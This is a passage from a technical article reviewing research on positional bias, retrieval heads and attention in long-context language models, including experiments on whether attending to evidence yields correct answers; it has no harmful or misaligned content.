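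| Stop late heads at the question mark from attending to "may claim" | "No" gains in the "except" version, and "Yes" weakens but still wins in the "even" version |

The third experiment is the most informative because a model that ignored the exception would also answer "Yes", but blocking its late heads would not reveal a correct "No". The shortcut may be weaker here than in the animal prompts, because "amphibian" and "frog" appear together throughout a model's training data, whereas "may claim" is not consistently associated with "Yes".

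## Does it matter where in the text the evidence stands?

The exception in Ana's rule is in the middle of a sentence, wherever the rule appears. The rule itself may also be in the middle of a long text, such as on page 40 of an 80-page staff handbook. Research on position mostly concerns where a passage is in a long text. Researchers move a whole document or passage to different places in the text without changing the sentences inside it.

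### Lost in the middle, then and now

The best-known result dates from 2023. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document from the first place to the last. The models answered best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern now called "lost in the middle". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, repeated the test with 20 documents on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by another language model:

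| Position of the answer document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 452 questions | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| 735 other questions | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |

Newer models show much less of this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used the same five positions among 20 documents, with 500 questions in each of several languages. They report the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst position:

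| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Vicuna's gap by the same measure was about 12 points, though on different questions. A gap of 2.1 points is roughly ten questions out of 500, and the difference between the best and worst of five scores is almost always above zero, even if position has no effect. The 2023 effect has therefore nearly disappeared for large models reading 20 short documents in English. The gap doesn't show which position was worst, so the larger gaps for small models and other languages may not be due to lower scores in the middle.

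Models still have trouble with longer and more confusing texts. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a text and filled the rest with other material. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, moving the problem to the middle of 64,000 tokens lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B by 94 points and that of MiMo-v2-Flash by 88. Three of the four newest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, stayed within 4 points of their score with the problem at the end. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all nine models lost accuracy, the four newest by between 16 and 56 points.

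This experiment moved the question along with its evidence. In a text full of unanswered problems, a model must work out which one to solve, and many of the errors look like failures to do so. In the five models from the first round of tests, 76% of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a filler problem when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. With ordinary prose as filler, three of these five models stayed within 4 points at every length. The result is better evidence that models confuse similar requests than that they cannot find a fact in the middle. Each figure rests on only 50 problems.

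The effect also depends on the task and the training. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes that peak to shallow cues around the gap. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model as it trains on long texts. In needle tests of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the answer was at first hardest for the model to predict when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through. More training reduced this weakness considerably.

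### Why the ends have an advantage

Two theories from 2026 derive a U-shaped curve from the design of the transformer itself. In both, the curve shows influence, meaning how strongly each input token affects the vector or prediction at the last position.

Suppose a text has four tokens and every token divides its attention evenly between itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, each token makes up a quarter of what the last position has read. In the second layer, the last position again reads all four positions, but the later ones now include information from the tokens before them. All four positions contain something of token 1, while only the last contains anything of token 4. The causal mask therefore gives early tokens more routes to the answer, and each extra layer adds to this advantage.

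The residual stream works the other way. It carries each position's vector forward unchanged, so the last token keeps a direct route to its own position. If attention and the residual stream each have half the weight, the influence on the last position is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
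| Two layers, half attention and half residual stream | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last row is already U-shaped because tokens in the middle have fewer routes than the first token and lack the last token's direct route.

For a model with many layers, let $A_t$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it is, and $\lambda_t$ the weight of attention relative to the residual stream. The influence after $T$ layers is the last row of

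$$P = R_T R_{T-1} \cdots R_1, \qquad R_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A_t$$

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) applies this to untrained models. Their queries and keys are random, so attention is even on average, as in the example. Chowdhury compared the predicted curve with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on a text of 2,048 tokens. Positions ranked almost identically in both, with a correlation of 0.99. A trained version of the model kept the overall U-shape but also had spikes at the boundaries between documents.

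Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, study trained models and add the effect of positional encoding, the information about word order that models feed into their attention scores. An encoding that favours nearby tokens shifts influence towards the end of the text. They estimated $\lambda_t$ in each layer by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the residual stream, then tested the predictions in 30 combinations of ten models and three collections of text. They scored the fit by the average distance, as a share of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. It was 0.09 with the estimated values, 0.60 when they gave attention half the weight in every layer, and 0.62 without a residual stream.

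The difference between 0.09 and 0.60 shows how much the mixing weight matters. In a model with 24 layers, the last token's direct route keeps $(1-\lambda)^{24}$ of the total influence, which is 8% if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and less than a ten-millionth if $\lambda$ is 0.5. A residual stream therefore gives recent tokens a strong advantage only if each layer's attention changes the stream fairly little.

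### Where the theories disagree

Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory is partly circular because it takes its mixing weights, $\lambda_t$, from trained models, and so cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. The objection is fair if the question is where the bias comes from, but $\lambda_t$ is only one number per layer and does not itself favour any position. In models with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty for distance, the predictions still fitted well when Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the attention scores. In models with rotary encoding, they had to keep averaged attention from the trained model, so the circularity is harder to rule out.

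The theories also differ on the role of positional encoding. Chowdhury found that removing rotary encoding from the untrained model made practically no difference, and concludes that attempts to flatten the effect of distance address the wrong cause. That doesn't follow for trained models, whose queries and keys are no longer random. Ma and colleagues changed the rotary encoding in Vicuna so that documents seemed closer together. The original model became even weaker when the evidence was in the middle, whereas a fine-tuned version's accuracy became more even across positions.

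Neither theory predicts accuracy, as both papers acknowledge. A token can have little influence on average and still determine the answer when the question is about it, because a retrieval head can give that one token a large weight. The theories describe a disadvantage that this weight has to offset.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied the effect of position at the scale closest to a single sentence. They slid a ten-word window along a text and used gradients to measure how much each position in each layer contributed to the prediction of the next word. The last positions mattered more in deeper layers, while a small advantage for the first positions faded after the early layers. The pattern hardly changed when they shuffled the words.

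Part of this is unavoidable because the model predicts from the last position, so everything useful must have moved there by the final layer. The results are clearer evidence of when information moves than of a growing preference for recent words. With 50 words instead of ten, the middle positions contributed noticeably less, but the study measured ordinary next-word prediction and did not test whether a model overlooks an exception in the middle of a sentence.

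### What training adds

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest instead that models learn to favour the two ends of the text because their training requires them to use both information from anywhere in the text and recent information.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. It learned to do this almost perfectly, usually beginning with the first items. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and it did better on those nearest the end. After training on both tasks together, two GPT-2 models showed U-shaped recall of the full list, remembering items at the start and end better than those in the middle. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything, but began from either end of the list.

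Architecture also mattered. T5, which has an encoder without a causal mask, recalled all parts of the list about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, which reads in order, favoured the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. This hurt recall of the whole list, especially its beginning, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few items. Because they disrupted whole layers, they may have removed more than the sinks.

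This account differs from Chowdhury's on whether the U-shape needs training, but the two are compatible if this one describes recall and Chowdhury's describes influence. An untrained model can have a U-shaped pattern of influence without being able to recall anything. The near-perfect recall of whole lists is a stronger challenge to Chowdhury's claim that the architecture makes retrieval from the middle difficult. It shows that a causal model can learn to retrieve from every position when its task requires it, though only on very short lists of 64 items.

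Ma and colleagues show how the order of training documents can teach a preference. Search engines return the most relevant-looking documents first, so if a training text keeps that order, the wrong documents near the top look more like answers than those near the bottom. A model that learns from such texts should trust an answer-like document less if it comes early. For the document $x_j$ in place $j$, the ideal reader's belief $r_j$ that it contains the answer is

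$$\log r_j = \log \pi_j + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often the answer appears in place $j$, $F_1$ is the probability of such a document if it holds the answer, $F_{0,j}$ is its probability as a wrong document in place $j$, and $c$ is the same for all places. Suppose $F_1$ is 0.8 for a document that looks like an answer, and $F_{0,j}$ is 0.4 in first place but 0.1 in last place. The ratio $F_1/F_{0,j}$ is then 2 in first place and 8 in last place, so an ideal reader should give the same document four times as much credit when it comes last.

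Fine-tuning Vicuna confirmed this. When the training documents kept their search order, accuracy at test time was 53.3% with the answer first and 67.5% with it last. When the researchers shuffled the documents and put the answer in a random place in training, accuracy at test time was 62.2% with the answer first, 65.3% with it last, and 65.2% on average at the three middle positions.

Their full method also replaces the usual training target, a correct answer from the dataset, with the answer that the model gives when it reads the relevant document alone. Training on 2,287 examples took under an hour and raised Vicuna's accuracy at the three middle positions by 8 to 17 points. The worst position also improved in the five other models they tested. Most of the gain came through the value and output matrices (the heads' OV circuits) in the lower and middle layers, and retrieval heads came to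 depend more on content and less on position. These gains from so little training suggest that the architecture makes models weaker in the middle of the text but does not make that weakness permanent.

### Rotary encoding and retrieval heads

Most open models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Because both rotate, their dot product depends on the distance between them. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own speed. Pair $i$, counting from 0, rotates by $\theta^{-2i/128}$ radians per token, where developers choose the base $\theta$. A higher base slows the rotation, and developers often raise it to let a model handle longer texts.

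*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* tests whether slower rotation leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads. Four models gave no sign of this:

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The models also differ in their training data and design, so the table cannot show the effect of the base alone. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have the same base but very different numbers of retrieval heads.

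In a more direct experiment on OLMo 2, the researcher set the 32 slowest-turning dimensions to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads. Accuracy on needle tests of 4,096 tokens fell from 100% to 18%, but removing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Removing only the 16 slowest lowered it to 88.5%, and doing the same to other heads in the same layers had no effect. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing 16 dimensions reduced accuracy to 31% but also made ordinary text about 10% harder to predict, so the damage was less specific to retrieval.

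The formula suggests why these dimensions matter. With OLMo's base, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens. The 16 slowest pairs each need at least 118,000 tokens for a full turn, so over a text of 4,096 tokens they turn by at most about 12 degrees. Their contribution to the attention score is therefore almost the same wherever the evidence is, and a head that uses them can match a question to its evidence by content with little interference from distance. The dependence on the slowest dimensions appeared in all five models that the researcher patched in this way, and in Qwen it was somewhat stronger at 8,192 tokens than at 4,096.

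### Heads that follow the evidence when it moves

If position affects attention, a head may look like a retrieval head just because the evidence was in a position where the head tends to attend anyway. To address this, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, move the evidence and keep only the heads whose attention follows it.

They used 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with two documents that together hold the answer and eight that do not. They inserted the two relevant documents at nine different places among the others, which made 45,000 texts. For each text, they averaged a head's attention over the tokens of each document, once from the question and once from the model's answer. A head counts as activated if it gives both relevant documents more attention than any of the other eight. To become an Expert Head, it has to meet two conditions at every one of the nine places:

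- It is activated for more than 60% of the questions.
- Its attention to the relevant documents is in the top 10% among activated heads.

Only 18 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B passed at every position, along with 12 of 1,024 in Mistral 7B and 14 of 784 in Qwen2.5 7B. Most were in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat deeper in Qwen. Many more heads passed at some positions but not others. When the relevant documents were at either end of the text, more heads activated, but their attention was weaker. When the documents were in the middle, fewer heads activated, but they attended more strongly. The models therefore seem to depend on fewer heads for evidence in the middle of the text, which fits the lower accuracy the researchers saw there on these multi-hop questions.

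They then used five Expert Heads from each model to rank ten documents by a vote. The table shows what percentage of the top two places went to relevant documents, using heads selected by attention from the answer. BGE was the strongest of the separate search models they tested:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Heads, Llama 3 8B | 90.7 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| Expert Heads, Mistral 7B | 88.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
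| Expert Heads, Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5 | 77.9 | 82.7 |
| BGE | 75.2 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| Asking Llama 3 8B to rank them | 66.3 | 76.5 | 69.6 |
| Asking Mistral 7B to rank them | 36.5 | 45.1 | 39.7 |
| Asking Qwen2.5 7B to rank them | 77.8 | 76.6 | 76.7 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, BGE did better than Mistral's Expert Heads and about as well as the other two models' heads, although the paper concludes that Expert Heads substantially beat every search model on every dataset. BGE also beat all three sets of heads selected by attention from the question, which scored between 70.7 and 74.7. Expert Heads had their largest lead on HotpotQA, the dataset the researchers used to select them. They lead on every dataset on two other measures, which give more credit for ranking relevant documents higher. But on one of these, NDCG@2, some of the search models' scores are lower than the usual formula allows given the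 share of relevant documents they found, so it is safer to rely on the simpler measure used in the comparisons above.

Mistral's attention heads identified the right documents about twice as often as the model did when asked to rank them in writing. Its attention evidently contained the information, but the model could not turn it into a ranked list. The researchers did not disable the heads, so the ranking does not show how much the model's answers depend on them.

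### Subtracting the positional bias

Another approach keeps all the heads and corrects their attention for position. Ma and colleagues write the evidence that a retrieval head collects for document $d$ as

$$\ell_d = \beta c_d + u(s_d)$$

where $c_d$ measures how well the content matches, $\beta$ is the weight of content, and $u(s_d)$ is a bonus that depends only on the document's place $s_d$. Suppose the handbook page with Ana's rule stands in the middle and gets 3.0 for content and 0.5 for its place, while an irrelevant page at the start gets 1.0 and 3.0. The irrelevant page wins by 4.0 to 3.5. If researchers can estimate the bonuses and subtract them, the relevant page wins by 3.0 to 1.0.

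Hsieh and colleagues proposed a calibration of this kind in 2024. According to Chowdhury, they found a U-shaped attention bias, favoring the beginning and end of the text regardless of relevance, and removing it significantly improved the models' use of information in the middle.

*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting for positional bias can replace repeated attention sorting. An automated research system designed the study, ran it and wrote most of the paper. Attention sorting measures how much attention each document receives when the model starts its answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use information best. The standard method does this five times, which is slow. If repetition only compensates for positional bias, a single sort that corrects for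 the bias should work just as well.

The system estimated the bias from the text itself. Nearly all of its roughly 166 documents were irrelevant, so the typical attention at each place shows what that place receives regardless of content. It then subtracted this from each document's attention, or divided by it, and sorted once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on texts of about 28,000 tokens:

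| Method | Llama 2 7B, 32K version | Llama 2 7B, YaRN 64K version |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, an uncorrected sort already moved the right document almost to the end, which left little to correct. In the second model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they come from the same questions used to choose its settings.

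The study did not test why repetition helps. One possible reason is that the method adds up attention over all heads and layers, so the few heads that track the evidence make up a small part of the total. Subtracting the average bias leaves much of the other heads' noise. Sorting again also lets the model process the document anew from a better position, which a correction cannot do. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* similarly argues that methods that adjust attention weights can only rescale a signal that rotary encoding has already weakened.

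### Question first or text first?

Accuracy also depends on whether the question or the text comes first. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, almost the same as without any passage.

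Unfamiliarity with the second order explains little of this gap. Instruction-tuned models had nearly the same gap as their base versions, and five solved examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options at least as accurately when the passage came last, so forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap either.

Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the causal mask. If the options come first, their tokens can't attend to the passage, so the vector for option B is the same whatever the passage says. The final position can still attend to both, but it has to compare them in one step, using option vectors that contain no information from the passage. Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, had a gap of only 2.3 points. The gap was close to zero in BERT and similar models, but this would also happen if these older models could hardly use the passage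 in either order.

Interventions on the models support the explanation, though they don't account for the whole gap:

| Order and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 54.5 |
| Passage last, option vectors patched in from the other order | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8 |

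Patching the options' vectors closed about 40% of the gap, and simply repeating the options closed a little over half. Blocking the options' attention left the models scoring well below what they reached without a passage. That is more damage than we would expect from the explanation alone, so the intervention must have disturbed something else as well. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points, presumably because the new tokens come after the passage and the options and can attend to both.

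For a question like Ana's, which has no list of options, the mask could also favour putting the question before the rule. The token "20" could then attend to "12", and the model could begin comparing the two distances while processing the exception. Ok and Lee always moved the question and the options together, so their experiment doesn't show which order would work better for Ana.

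## Does attending to the evidence mean the answer is right?

A model that wrongly answers "Yes" to Ana's question may have missed the exception, or attended to it but failed to apply it. Earlier examples include both kinds of error. In Wu and colleagues' failed needle test, the retrieval heads were no longer attending to the needle. The shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog" led to errors even in models that had reacted to "not". If missed evidence causes most errors, attention to the evidence should predict which answers are right.

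### Predicting errors from attention

In an early test, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, gave Llama 2 models no document and asked for facts the models had learned in training, such as the year a basketball player was born. The researchers looked at constraint tokens, the words in a question that restrict its answer, such as the player's name or, in a question about films, perhaps the names of a director and an award.

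In each layer, they measured the length of the vector that the heads bring from a constraint token $c$ to the last position $T$:

$$\left\lVert \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{Tc}\, W_O^{h}\, v_c^{h} \right\rVert$$

The sum runs over the layer's heads $h$. The measure combines attention weights with the output of the OV circuits, so a head that attends strongly but writes almost nothing adds little to it. But the length of a vector doesn't show whether it pushes the model towards the right year or a wrong one.

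The models were more accurate on questions where this measure was larger. The researchers built SAT Probe, a simple classifier that predicts errors from attention to the constraints. On ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts, it predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did. It could also predict them halfway through the layers, before the model had produced an answer.

Familiarity could explain much of this. The attention weights also correlated with a player's fame (rank correlation of at least 0.65), and the models had learned more about famous players. A famous name may therefore produce both strong attention and a correct answer. Making a model attend more to an obscure player's name would not help if the model had never learned the player's birth year. More attention to the right place is more likely to help when the prompt contains a document with the answer.

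### One relevant document among twenty

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, studied that case in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 672 heads. They used 2,654 questions from Google searches, half for selecting heads and half for testing. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each head, they added up the attention weights on the relevant document as the model generated each token of its answer, then averaged these totals across the tokens.

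Only 2 heads gave the relevant document an average of more than 0.2 of their attention, while 37 gave it more than 0.1 and 113 more than 0.05. A head that spread all its attention evenly over 20 equally long documents would give each one 0.05, so most heads did not favour the relevant document. Zhu and colleagues call the heads with the highest averages contextual heads. Most of the 37 heads above 0.1 are in layers 8 to 18 of the model's 28. Only 5 of the top 20 heads are also in the top 20 by Wu and colleagues' copy-paste score.

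The researchers then compared right and wrong answers. They kept only questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone, which removes questions that were simply too hard for it. The table shows how the top head divided its attention:

| Share of attention | Right with 20 documents | Wrong with 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 0.290 | 0.106 |
| Irrelevant document with the most attention | 0.125 | 0.202 |
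| All 19 irrelevant documents | 0.437 | 0.612 |
| Attention sink | 0.114 | 0.093 |

The relevant document received the most attention when the answer was right, but when the answer was wrong, some irrelevant document received about twice as much attention as the relevant one. The next four heads followed the same pattern.

When the answer was wrong, the head still gave the relevant document over three times as much attention as the 19 irrelevant ones, which received an average of 0.032 each. When the answer was right, the relevant document got more than twelve times as much as the average irrelevant one. The wrong answers therefore look more like the result of competition from the other documents than of a failure to detect the evidence.

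These figures don't show whether attention determines the answer or the reverse, because the researchers measured attention while the model was writing. If something else had already determined that the answer would come from the wrong document, the heads might attend there only to copy the words.

### Changing the attention by hand

Zhu and colleagues changed the attention weights to test the direction of causation. If a head gave the relevant document a total weight of $\pi$, they replaced it with $\pi^\tau$ and rescaled the other weights so that all the weights still summed to 1. An exponent $\tau$ below 1 raises the document's share, and one above 1 lowers it. For example, a share of 0.106 becomes 0.80 with $\tau = 0.1$ and practically zero with $\tau = 1000$.

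| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, no intervention | 59% |
| 20 documents, more attention to the relevant one in 20 contextual heads | 91.6% |
| 20 documents, less attention to the relevant one | 32.0% |
| Relevant document alone | 84.7% |
| The 19 irrelevant documents alone | 27.6% |

Reducing attention to the relevant document hurt performance almost as much as removing the document. Raising attention in fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so the effect depends on the choice of heads. Too much intervention also lowered accuracy, which fell below the 59% baseline when the researchers applied the strongest increase to 600 heads.

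This is good evidence that attention in these heads affects the answer. But the method uses a label that marks the relevant document, so it shows what the model could do if something else had already located the evidence. Oddly, the intervention scored higher than giving the model only the relevant document, though removing distraction should at best equal that score. The extra attention may also make the model follow the document's wording more closely, which would raise the score because the researchers compared answers with a fixed list of accepted ones.

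The last row shows that the model got more than a quarter of the questions right without the relevant document, either from memory or because another document happened to contain a usable answer.

### Steering without knowing the relevant document

In ordinary use, nobody has labelled the relevant document. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for "focus directions", fixed vectors that make a head attend more to relevant text. They trained one vector for each head's queries, $d_Q$, and one for its keys, $d_K$, to maximise attention to the relevant document. At test time they add both with strength $\alpha$, so the score before scaling and softmax becomes

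$$(q_i + \alpha d_Q) \cdot (k_j + \alpha d_K)$$

The best setting, with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the top 20 heads, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, about a quarter of the gain that labels made possible. Stronger steering helped less at $\alpha = 0.5$, where accuracy was 65.1%, and hurt at $\alpha = 1$, where it was 45.8%. At high strengths, attention to the most distracting document also rose.

The formula suggests why the method is limited. If we multiply it out, the terms that contain $d_K$ are the same for every token $j$, apart from any effect of position, so the softmax cancels them. The only other change to the score is $\alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j$, which depends on the key but not on the question. Because the question comes after the documents, the causal mask also prevents it from affecting their keys. In a single head, steering can therefore favour document text over the attention sink,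 but it can't add a preference for the document that fits the question. Any improvement in matching must come indirectly, for example when steered heads in earlier layers change the queries in later ones.

The researchers could not have trained that preference directly either, because they trained the vectors on prompts with only the relevant document. Their measurements fit this account, since most of the additional attention came from the sink and irrelevant documents lost none.

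Steering attention had mixed results on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks. With texts of 32,000 tokens, the best of four settings raised the average score of all five models, but only by 0.04 to 0.74 points, and in one case the best setting steered attention away from relevant text. With 64,000 tokens, two of the five models did best without steering. Some single tasks had larger gains, such as a needle test with several keys at 64,000 tokens, where Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved from 48% to 63%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that each task may need its own steering direction.

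### Hidden states that contain the location

Other studies found cases where a model had located the evidence, in some sense, but still gave a wrong answer. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, examined the residual stream instead of individual heads. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model either to find an identifier's partner among 100 pairs of random identifiers or to answer a question given 30 documents. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict, from the vector at the last token, which pair or document held the answer.

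The best layer's classifier was more accurate than the model's answers wherever the evidence appeared in the text. On the identifier task, the classifier was almost perfect, even when the model answered incorrectly or replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Lu and colleagues describe this as a model that knows but doesn't tell.

The comparison may overstate the gap. The classifier must choose one of 100 positions, while the model must reproduce a random 32-digit identifier. A model that always read from the right place and copied each digit correctly 99% of the time would get the whole identifier right only 72% of the time. The researchers also trained the classifier with the correct positions, so it may have learned to extract information that the model's later layers never use. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a document's location is different from being able to use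 its contents.

In tests with 35 to 50 documents, the later the layer where the classifier peaked for a given evidence position, the less accurate the model's answers were for that position. This may be because locating evidence late leaves fewer layers to process it, or because some positions make evidence harder both to locate and to use.

Mistral 7B shows a similar gap. Its Expert Heads ranked documents far better than the model did in writing. Here too, the model had to produce a different kind of output from the one the researchers read from its internals.

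### High attention and poor citations

*MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that read images and video can cite the evidence for their answers. The benchmark has 2,280 questions with up to 128,000 tokens of numbered pages, photographs or video frames. After each statement, the model must give the numbers of the items that support it. Another language model judged whether the answer was correct and whether the cited items supported it.

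For some models, the researchers also calculated how much of the evidence received high attention during the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well when both attention and citations were good, but its correctness score fell to 38.89 out of 100 when it attended to the evidence and cited badly. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B often answered wrongly even when it attended to the evidence and cited it properly. The researchers conclude that high attention is necessary but not sufficient.

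The support is stronger for the claim that attending to the evidence is not sufficient for a right answer than for the claim that it is necessary. The results suggesting it is necessary come from comparing different questions without changing the attention, so hard questions could have led to both poor citations and wrong answers. A model could also answer from memory without attending to the evidence, as more than a quarter of the answers in the Focus Directions experiment suggest.

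The full benchmark shows that citations and correctness can come apart in both directions:

| Model and task | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finding an item among many | 51.2 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, questions over several sources | 42.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, questions over several sources | 85.9 | 84.0 |

Qwen often gave the right answer with the wrong support. Gemma's citations scored much better than its answers. This can happen because the citation score measures whether the cited items support the model's statement, not whether that statement answers the question. With the expenses rule, a model could correctly cite "Staff may claim travel costs" and still be wrong about Ana.

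### Systems that have the evidence and still fail

Two studies from 2026 test whether a system had access to the evidence when it gave a wrong answer, but they look at whole systems and do not measure attention heads.

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems that answer questions about a user from a long history of conversations. Some put the whole history in the prompt, while others search it or store summaries. A question might ask for the user's current job, an earlier job or how the job changed over time.

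For 300 questions, the researchers checked whether a simple search tool could find the conversation containing the evidence, and compared this with one system's original answers. The tool found the conversation for 279 questions, but the system had answered 220 of those incorrectly. Across all 13 systems, the share of the 279 questions answered incorrectly ranged from 69% to 88%.

Long and colleagues then gave GPT-4o mini the labelled evidence for each system's unsolved questions. It answered 80 to 84% of them correctly, so most were not impossible or badly written. They conclude that the main problem is using evidence, not retrieving it.

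That conclusion depends on a loose meaning of "retrieved". The search tool found a whole conversation rather than the relevant sentence, and some of the 13 systems never showed that conversation to the model that wrote the answer. The clearest cases are the three systems with the whole history in the prompt, which failed on 224 to 232 of the 279 questions. But even for these systems, supplying the labelled evidence separately removed the need to find it in a long text. A model whose retrieval heads missed the relevant sentence would fail with the full history and succeed with the labelled evidence. *MemTrace* would count this as a failure to use evidence, although the retrieval heads had failed to find it.

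Diehl and Lim (2026) used a stricter test in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*. Their system answers multi-hop questions by choosing paragraphs to open, then calling the model a final time with only the question and the collected text. They ran it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference. For 1,510 of these, the system had opened every paragraph that the dataset marks as necessary.

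For example, one question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. One paragraph identifies Eleanor de Bohun as his mother, and another identifies Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. A model using Reflexion, an older method that lets a system try again with notes on its earlier failures, opened both paragraphs in all five attempts but named Eleanor, the mother, every time. Attention to the right names would not have been enough here, because the model had to combine the two family relationships.

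The 1,510 cases include some acceptable answers, because the scoring required a match with the reference after minor normalisation. Haiku 4.5 matched the reference on 54.3% of HotpotQA questions, but its average word overlap with the reference was 72.6%. Many of the answers marked wrong must therefore have been at least partly right.

Two further tests strengthen the case for reading failures. In a version where the system had to search Wikipedia, Diehl and Lim compared the answer that GPT-4.1 Mini gave during the search with its answer from a fresh call on the same collected text. Over 909 questions, the fresh call raised the word-overlap score from 43.6 to 64.8, though some of this gain may come from wording. They also supplied the missing paragraphs for the 1,248 failures that lacked them. This produced 335 exact matches, compared with 17 when they repeated the call on the original text.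 Missing evidence caused some errors, but nearly three quarters of these answers still failed after the model had received everything.

### The case that retrieval is the bottleneck

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They also studied whole systems, but they use "retrieval" to mean a separate search step that runs before the model reads anything. This step converts passages and questions into vectors and selects the passages closest to the question.

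Their first dataset has 2,255 questions about 609 news articles, and each question needs two to four facts. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The researchers then tested three models on 50 of these questions. In one condition, a model received passages that the search had selected from all 609 articles. In the other, it received every relevant article in full, plus 20 irrelevant ones:

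| Percentage of questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the top 10 passages | 60 | 48 | 44 |
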